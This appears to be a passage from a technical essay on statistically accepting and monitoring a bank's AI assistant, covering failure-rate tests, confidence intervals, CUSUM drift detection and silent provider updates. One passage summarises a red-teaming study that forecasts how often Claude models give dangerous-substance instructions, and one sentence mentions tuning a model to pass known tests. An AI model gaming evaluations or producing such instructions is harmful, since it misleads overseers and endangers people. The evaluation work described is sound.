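| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Nine hundred extra replies barely reduce the standard error if they come from the same 100 prompts. Even with unlimited runs of those prompts, it would not fall below 0.0346.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this split familiar to people who test language models, and much later work starts from it. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, so W is twice as large as B. Running each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

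Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs can narrow a confidence interval. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The study used a temperature of 0.3 where it could be set, and a higher temperature would probably make repetition more useful.

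They also found that a common shortcut, pooling all the runs as though each came from a different problem, makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

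New prompts are not always cheap, since someone may have to write each one and establish the right answer. If a new prompt costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per prompt as

k = √(W × c_p / (B × c_g))

With the bank's values of B and W, two runs per prompt are best if a new prompt costs 12 times as much as a run, and four are best if it costs 48 times as much. A bank with years of customer questions on file can get prompts almost for free, so it should run each one once.

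### When repeated runs are worth buying

When a validator compares two versions of a model on the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variance between prompts. The variance between runs remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that differences between runs usually added more variance to the difference in scores than the choice of prompts did.

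Wang's example is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the validator ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons:

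n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance between questions in the difference between the two models' long-run scores. The variances between runs are σ_A² and σ_B², and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. With 198 questions, the same ω² and a variance between runs of 1/6 for each model, increasing the runs per question from one to ten for both models lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

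Repeated runs are also the only way to measure how reliable a system is on a single prompt. Suppose one agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of success on each task. A test with one run per task would give them the same expected score, but the first agent would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks and the second on about 43%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports a real case in which a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logic. Their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions.

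Running each prompt two or three times in a small pilot is usually enough to estimate B and W. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach within a single test, dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats and reporting a narrower confidence interval when the repeats agree. On a set of programming tasks, with 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

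### Prompts that resemble each other

Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent. A validator who is short of customer questions might take 200 real ones and reword each in ten ways. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (v − 1)ρ

where v is the number of prompts from each source and ρ is the correlation between scores on prompts from the same source. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 2,000 questions are worth about 364 independent ones.

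The correlation varies greatly between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same problem in a maths test that creates versions by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the right score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, the correlation was 0.037. With that correlation, the bank's 2,000 questions would give about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

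A validator can use results from earlier systems to plan for this. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much grouping would widen the spread for a typical new system, except when all the tasks came from one project. The prediction has to allow for how the validator draws the sample. On the maths test, the textbook formula above understated the effect by 13% to 21%, because it leaves out the precision that the ungrouped score gains when the validator draws many templates from a small pool.

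Miller recommends a standard error that treats questions about the same text as a group. On one reading test, the grouped standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. However, grouped standard errors are unreliable with only a few groups, so drawing prompts from many sources is safer.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. If the observed rate is p̂, the interval is

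p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This works well with thousands of results and rates far from 0 and 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how it fails with fewer than a few hundred results. In the paper's simulations, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

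Rare failures make this worse. If the assistant fails 1% of the time and the validator tests it on 200 questions, the interval contains the true rate only about 86.5% of the time, mainly because 13% of such tests find no failures. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the assistant could never fail.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a bell-curve test would not reject, where the test uses the spread expected at that rate instead of the spread estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval is found by treating all rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. With s failures in n replies, this gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, whose middle 95% is the interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the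 true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but is usually wider than necessary.

| 95% interval | No failures in 200 | Two failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian | 0% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 3.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% |

The choice among the last three methods hardly matters here. For acceptance, the exact method has the advantage of matching the sample sizes derived above. After 299 good replies, its one-sided 95% upper limit is just under 1%.

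Miller recommends the bell-curve formula only for tests with many questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The two papers' advice therefore conflicts less than a reader might expect from their titles. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, so a validator has little reason to risk using the bell-curve formula.

### What official guidance asks for

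NIST's report, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the test but not on the wider population. A bank nearly always needs a claim about the wider population, since its customers won't ask exactly the questions in the test.

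NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. On data from 22 language models, these methods gave narrower intervals than simple averages. But they need extra assumptions, and a bank testing one assistant once has far less data to check those assumptions.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. It recommends calculating the number of test items from the statistical power the evaluator needs, running each item several times and reporting uncertainty. It also describes preregistration, or settling methods before collecting data, as best practice. It gives no sample sizes or acceptance limits,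 and mainly covers tests of what models can do rather than how often they misbehave.

As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and the rest for the final test. This could leave a bank with too little test data. A bank with 1,000 questions would have 200 to 300 for the decision, barely enough for the smallest test of a 1% limit. The document also says that absolute numbers matter more than percentages, so the bank should first set aside the questions it needs for the final test and then tune on the rest.

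### Failures too rare to sample

Direct sampling becomes impractical as the failure limit falls. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 replies without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. A bank whose assistant writes 2,000 replies a month would see a 1-in-100,000 failure about once every four years, and may accept that risk if the worst outcome is one wrong deadline. A provider with a billion users can't ignore such rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if all of those users ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

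Importance sampling reduces the number of outputs needed. Researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version and correct for the alteration. If the real model gives output y_i probability p(y_i) and the altered one gives it q(y_i), the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ_i 1{y_i fails} × p(y_i)/q(y_i)

Suppose the real model gives a dangerous reply once in a million runs and the altered model gives one once in ten. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model will contain about 100 dangerous replies, each with a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated rate for the real model is one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by steering the real model's internal activations. A validator needs the output probabilities from both models, which usually requires access to their parameters.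 The estimate omits any kind of failure that the altered model never produces.

Searching for rare prompts instead of rare outputs can fail in the same way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the bad behaviour. This can be tiny but is rarely zero. They then convert it to a score:

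ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the bank's questions have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-464 chance. The score then rises by 0.405 when n grows tenfold. If it keeps rising at that rate, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 have at least a 6.5% chance of a bad reply. The bank would have predicted a serious fault without testing any question that often triggers it.

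The team tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, with prompts that another model wrote to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

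An acceptance limit needs more accuracy than this, since a rate of 1% is only ten times a rate of 0.1%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which misses outputs that give the same information in other words. The prompts in the small and large sets came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when customers start asking new kinds of questions. A bank could still use the method to decide which prompts to investigate. Investigating them would be another good use for repeated runs, because measuring a small elicitation probability takes many runs.

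### Stopping a test early

Ordinary tests assume that the sample size was fixed in advance, though a validator may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the bank plans 299 replies with no failures allowed and finds one failure. It extends the test to 473 replies with one failure allowed, then, after a second failure, to 628 replies with two allowed. Each of these tests alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time now has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.3% of the time. If the bank kept extending the test without limit, that assistant would eventually pass.

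Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that repeated prompting and selective use of outputs both raise this problem, and recommends methods that stay valid whenever the validator stops. One of these keeps a running score of the evidence against the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. The score starts at 1. For each reply, the validator multiplies it by the probability of that result if the rate were, say, 0.2%, divided by its probability if the rate were 1%:

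good reply: 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081

failure: 0.002/0.01 = 0.2

The assistant passes if the score ever reaches 20. When the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the consumer's risk is at most 5%, however often the validator looks at the results. At higher failure rates, the average multiplier is below 1, so the 5% limit still holds. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the general form of this rule, in which the validator rejects the null hypothesis when the score, known as an e-process, reaches 1/α for a permitted risk of α.

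An assistant with no failures passes after 373 replies instead of 299, but one failure no longer ends the test. Each failure instead adds about 200 good replies to the total needed. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 470 replies on average. The choice of 0.2% affects the test's speed but not its validity. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time would make almost no progress toward passing on average, so the bank should choose a rate close to the one it expects.

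*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool released by the UK AI Security Institute that solves a different problem. It stops a test when the estimate is precise enough or when more data has stopped improving it. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The questions have to come in random order, because an easy batch at the start could otherwise end the test too soon.

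The user chooses how precise the estimate must be. The nine trials allowed an interval 5 percentage points wide, which is too coarse for a 1% limit. The tool adds a safeguard when the measured rate is below 1%, but not when it is close to 100%, so a bank should count failures rather than good replies. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

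Running scores also let a validator choose the next prompt based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this to search for faults while still controlling false alarms. But prompts chosen because they seem likely to expose faults are not a random sample of customers' questions, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate customers will see.

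### A worked acceptance plan

Suppose the bank wants to show that, at the live settings, fewer than 1% of replies to questions like last quarter's will have a missing or wrong deadline. The validator draws 2,000 of last quarter's questions at random from the bank's records, with at most one from each customer and none that the developers have seen. The validator runs each question once, in a new session and in random order, spreading the runs over busy and quiet times. Bank staff grade every reply, because a model grader's mistakes could easily outnumber the real failures. At a minute per reply, grading takes at most about 33 hours.

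The plan allows the test to end in three ways:

- The assistant fails as soon as it has 13 failures.
- It passes early if the running score described above reaches 100. This takes 573 good replies with no failures, 773 with one, 973 with two, and so on.
- Otherwise, it passes after 2,000 replies if it has at most 12 failures.

The early rule has a consumer's risk of at most 1% and the final rule has one of 3.8%, so their combined risk is below 5%. Stopping at the 13th failure does not change the outcome, because the assistant could no longer pass the final rule. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% will almost always pass, after about 720 replies on average. The chance of rejection is about 1% at a true failure rate of 0.3% and about 21% at 0.5%. If all 2,000 replies are needed and nine are failures, the validator reports an estimated failure rate of 0.45% with a 95% upper limit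 of about 0.8%.

The average could still hide a fault in an important category. Suppose 5% of the questions are about fraud, and the assistant fails on 10% of those and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so it will probably pass. The plan therefore adds a separate test of 473 fraud questions with at most one failure allowed. The assistant has to pass both tests, which increases the developer's risk of failing but not the risk of accepting a bad assistant.

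The validator also picks 20 questions where a wrong deadline would be especially costly and runs each one 59 times. If the assistant fails on one of these questions 5% of the time, its 59 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Across all 1,180 runs, even an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time has a 69% chance of at least one failure, so the validator investigates a single failure instead of rejecting the assistant.

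If the assistant is rejected, the developers may fix it and try again. The validator then draws new questions, because otherwise the developers could correct only the replies that failed. Even with new questions, repeated attempts improve the odds of passing. An assistant whose failure rate stays at 1% has up to a 39% chance of passing the main test at least once in ten tries. The bank therefore records every attempt and lowers the consumer's risk it allows each time.

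## Detecting changes after a model has been accepted

An acceptance result applies only to the model, settings and population of prompts that were tested. Once the bank's assistant goes live, the provider may update the model, the bank's engineers may edit its instructions, and customers may start asking about different things. Any of these changes can raise the failure rate above the 1% limit.

Providers don't always announce changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine used version names, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one version. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. No provider gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety report. The bank should therefore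 request a fixed version where it can, and still test the live service.

### A running score for the failure rate

Xie describes the usual parts of a change detector. The validator picks a score to monitor, measures its normal behaviour over a reference window, and updates a running statistic as new results arrive. An alarm goes off when the statistic passes a threshold.

Suppose bank staff grade 50 randomly chosen live replies each working day, or about 1,000 a month. In the reference window, 1% of replies failed, and the bank wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 3%. It can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that hospitals now use to monitor surgery. The version that Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe starts at zero and adds a weight,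 W, after each result:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + W_t)

good reply: W = ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204

failure: W = ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.0986

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a 3% failure rate divided by its probability at 1%. The rule for stopping an acceptance test early used similar ratios, but the CUSUM can't fall below zero. Without that floor, a year of good replies would lower the sum so far that a bad month could go unnoticed.

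One failure raises the score to 1.10, and 54 good replies bring it back to zero. Suppose five failures arrive close together, with 20, 10, 15 and 10 good replies between them. The scores after each failure are 1.10, 1.79, 2.68, 3.48 and 4.37. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at the fifth failure, after 60 replies.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table shows the average number of graded replies before an alarm when the score starts at zero.

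| Threshold | False alarm, if the rate stays at 1% | Detection, if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 replies (about 3 months) | 185 replies (4 working days) |
| 4 | 8,000 replies (8 months) | 260 replies (5 working days) |
| 5 | 23,000 replies (almost 2 years) | 335 replies (7 working days) |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds about 75 replies to the delay but makes false alarms about a third as frequent. This is close to the best possible trade-off. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that every detector's delay has a lower limit, which the CUSUM approaches as false alarms become rarer. Smaller changes take longer to find. If the failure rate only doubles to 2%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 takes about 660 replies to detect the change.

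According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ results before a false alarm. For 8,000 replies, this gives a threshold of 9, although the table shows that 4 is enough. Using 9 instead of 4 would increase the delay from 260 replies to about 640. Hubig and colleagues instead simulate many sequences with no change, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of sequences exceed it. For the bank to have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the threshold would have to be about 7.3, and the delay would be about 510 replies.

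Small samples make changes hard to detect. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, hospitals with about seven relevant cases a year usually triggered no alarm within the year, even when their performance had worsened. A bank that grades only a few fraud replies a month would have the same problem if it scored them separately.

### Tracking the model's probabilities

Tracking the failure rate requires people to grade replies, and it can detect a fault only after customers have received bad replies. The validator can also send the same prompts to the service at regular intervals. Customers can't affect these results, so a lasting shift suggests that the model or the way the provider runs it has changed.

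Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a single letter, "x". They ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly between requests, mainly because of batching and differences between servers, so the test compares averages. If a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in two sets of requests, and n tokens appear in all, the statistic is

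S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

The method is cheap because each request uses little text. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the kernel test on whole replies. The method was also more sensitive, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.670 for the kernel test on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. It could often detect a single step of further training.

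The team then polled 189 live services from ten providers every hour for over four months. For each service, they compared each set of 24 requests with the next 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule is much less sensitive than the laboratory test, so it would have missed many small changes.

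It found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. It found no suspected changes on the 19 OpenAI services.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or how many others the rule missed. When the team asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the tokens' spelling changed but their probabilities did not.

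Many customers can't use this method because it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and treat it differently. A change that affects only later parts of a reply, such as a setting that makes replies shorter, might not alter the first token.

### Prompts on the edge between two answers

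A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the first token itself. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied for the top score. Rounding can change which of these nearly tied tokens the model outputs at temperature zero, and the same sensitivity to small differences makes the prompts good detectors.

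Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a change to the model shifts the gap between their scores by a small amount, δ. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of one run, which measures how easy the change is to detect, is then

δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

If the tokens are tied, p is 0.5 at every temperature, so lowering T from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 100. If one token's logit is higher by 1, the same change divides the ratio by about 40, because that token is then sampled almost every time. A validator should therefore use tied prompts and the lowest temperature available.

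To find prompts for which the model's top answers are nearly tied, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five of these prompts. At each later check, they draw three more answers to each prompt and compare how often each answer appears with its frequency in the reference set. If a prompt that used to give each of two answers half the time now always gives one, the model has probably changed.

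In laboratory tests on nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The kernel test, also run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. With up to 2,000 candidate prompts, the team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial services.

The study monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI confirmed one in its changelog, reporting that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven had no public confirmation, though a changelog entry about a similar swap may explain two of them. To filter out brief fluctuations, the study counted a change only if there were at least four days of stable answers before it and four days of different answers after it. A bank using that rule would wait at least four days for an alarm.

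*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses more text, with 800 short requests per check, and combines the evidence from successive checks. In its tests, deliberate changes to the model, its number format or its serving software raised an alarm at the next check, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. On live services, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, so its alarms could not be used to identify new changes.

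None of these methods shows whether a change is harmful. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that one provider's version of Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but severely degraded on problems needing several steps. The bank therefore has to rerun questions from its own acceptance test after an alarm.

### The 2025 Claude bugs

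Providers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs that made some Claude models' replies worse.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

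The other two bugs came from updates on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The other exposed a compiler fault that could make the program drop the most likely token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and deployed a fix for that bug on 4 September. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the whole incident as resolved on 17 September.

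Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a check for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it expects these tests to catch errors like the first bug.

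A customer would have struggled to detect that bug early. Suppose the bank's assistant had used Sonnet 4 and every reply to a misdirected request had failed. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the failure rate would have risen from 1% to about 1.8%, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would have taken about 900 graded replies, or 18 working days, to detect the change. If 16% of requests had kept going to the wrong servers, it would have taken fewer than 30 replies. Hourly probes with a fixed prompt would have reached a wrong server only about once every five days at first. Anthropic could have tested each group of servers separately, so that healthy traffic didn't dilute the fault.

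A second episode, in 2026, shows why the bank should test the whole assistant as well as the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the company's products: a default setting in Claude Code that made the model reason less, a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short. These changes did not affect the service that other companies use to reach the model directly, so probes sent there would have found nothing. Anthropic's usual evaluations also missed the effect of the new instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

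### Has the model changed, or have the users?

The failure rate can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the bank's assistant fails more often on fraud questions than on other questions. The table shows two ways its overall failure rate could go from 1% to 3%.

| | Share of questions about fraud | Failures on fraud | Failures on other questions | Overall failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
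| At acceptance | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Users change | 50% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Model changes | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The CUSUM on the overall rate can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in its inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives an example in which the model stayed the same but the questions became harder, and the paper's monitor raised an alarm, as intended.

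To find the cause, the validator can rerun 1,000 questions from the acceptance period on the live service. About 10 replies should fail, as before, if only the users have changed, and about 30 if the model has changed. Comparing the failure rate within each type of question also helps if each type has enough graded replies.

If the model has changed, the bank can ask the provider for an explanation, return to the earlier version if it is still available, or send questions to staff until a new version passes the acceptance test. If the users have changed, the bank needs a new sample of current questions, a new acceptance test and perhaps better instructions for handling fraud. The original result is still correct for the old mix of questions, but returning to an earlier version won't help. If both the model and the users have changed, the bank needs to respond to both changes.

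Hospitals face a similar problem when a surgeon starts treating sicker patients. They adjust the CUSUM for each patient's risk. If p_t is the normal failure probability for a given case and R is the increase in the odds of failure to detect, the weights become

success: W = −ln(1 − p_t + R × p_t)

failure: W = ln R − ln(1 − p_t + R × p_t)

With R = 3, a good reply about fraud lowers the bank's score by 0.104 and a good reply to another question lowers it by 0.010. A rise in the number of fraud questions therefore doesn't raise the score if the assistant handles them as well as before. But even with this kind of adjustment, Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found that a change in the mix of heart patients could almost double the number of false alarms, so the bank should recalculate its threshold when the mix of questions changes.

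*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied a large set of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The prompts changed over time and differed even more between places. The researchers then trained small models on prompts from one period, group of users or place and tested them on prompts from another. These models lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models trained on data that matched the test. Two equally good models would each lose up to half of their comparisons, so this figure doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%. The effect may be smaller for large general models, which the study didn't test.

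### When to validate again

Banks usually review models once a year, but many of the events that can invalidate an acceptance result happen between reviews. Informa Connect recommends revalidating after specific events, including changes the provider doesn't announce.

One of these is a stable average with a widening tail. Suppose the bank also scores how closely replies follow its official policy, from 0 to 1. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so about 2.3% are below 0.80. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, 16% will be below 0.80. A chart of the average would not show this change, but the bank could count every score below 0.80 as a failure and monitor the failure rate with a CUSUM.

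A change of grader is another trigger because it can shift the measured failure rate, which can cause a false alarm or hide a real change. The bank should set a new reference rate for the CUSUM before it switches graders.

| Trigger | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or an alarm from fixed prompts | Rerun the acceptance questions and compare the results by type of question |
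| A change to the assistant's instructions, source documents, safety filters or default settings | Test the whole assistant before the change goes live, if the bank controls it |
| A rising failure rate or a widening tail | Find out whether the model or the users changed |
| A new group of customers or type of question | Draw a new sample of questions and repeat the acceptance test |
| A new use, such as deciding disputes instead of explaining the rules | Set a new standard and validate for that use |
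| A change of grader | Check the new grader and set a new reference rate |
| A serious incident or near miss | Investigate the individual case and test similar questions |

Tests after an update need to cover each important type of question separately. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose blocking each update until it passes tests grouped by risk. They report early evidence that such tests can find faults that overall scores miss.

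Abraham and Bucknall suggest that the response to an alarm should depend on the type of change. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require disclosure. Their thresholds are only illustrative. A provider could also tune its model to pass a known set of test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifts.

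The bank should also decide in advance who responds to an alarm and what the assistant may do in the meantime. If the bank suspects that the assistant is getting deadlines wrong, it could have the app add the 120-day rule to every reply, or send dispute questions to staff, until the assistant passes a new test.

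## Whether guarantees about rates can support accountability

Suppose the bank accepted its assistant after nine failures in 2,000 test replies, and monitoring has raised no alarm since. The assistant then tells a customer that the deadline for disputing a payment is 60 days. The customer paid 80 days ago, so they give up on a $400 claim that they still had 40 days to make. This reply is consistent with the bank's claim that fewer than 1% of replies fail. An assistant that writes 2,000 replies a month and fails 1% of the time will write about 20 bad replies a month, so the bank expected that some customers would be misled.

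The danger is that nobody answers for the loss. The provider can say it served the promised model, the validator can say the test was sound, and the bank can say the failure rate is within its limit, and all three could be right. But answering for a loss can mean explaining it, paying for it or accepting blame for it, so somebody may owe this customer an explanation and $400 even if nobody deserves blame.

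### Where regulators accept rates

Regulators in other fields approve products knowing that some will fail. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and the regulator doesn't withdraw a medicine just because one patient has suffered such an effect. US and European guidance for large aircraft limits each type of failure that could destroy the plane to about once in a billion flight hours.

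These regulators rarely rely on the rate alone. Aviation rules, for example, forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is. Aircraft engineers can also estimate very low failure rates from the known failure rates of parts, which a bank can't do for a language model.

European rules on packaged food limit both the average shortfall and the shortfall in any single package. If the label says 500 grams, the average bag must contain at least that much, only about 1 bag in 40 may contain less than 485 grams, and none may contain less than 470. The bank could similarly promise that its failure rate will stay below 1% and that no reply will ask for a customer's PIN. A single reply that did so would break the second promise. Testing a sample of replies can't prove in advance that the bank will keep that promise, but the bank can block such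 replies with a filter and accept responsibility for any that get through.

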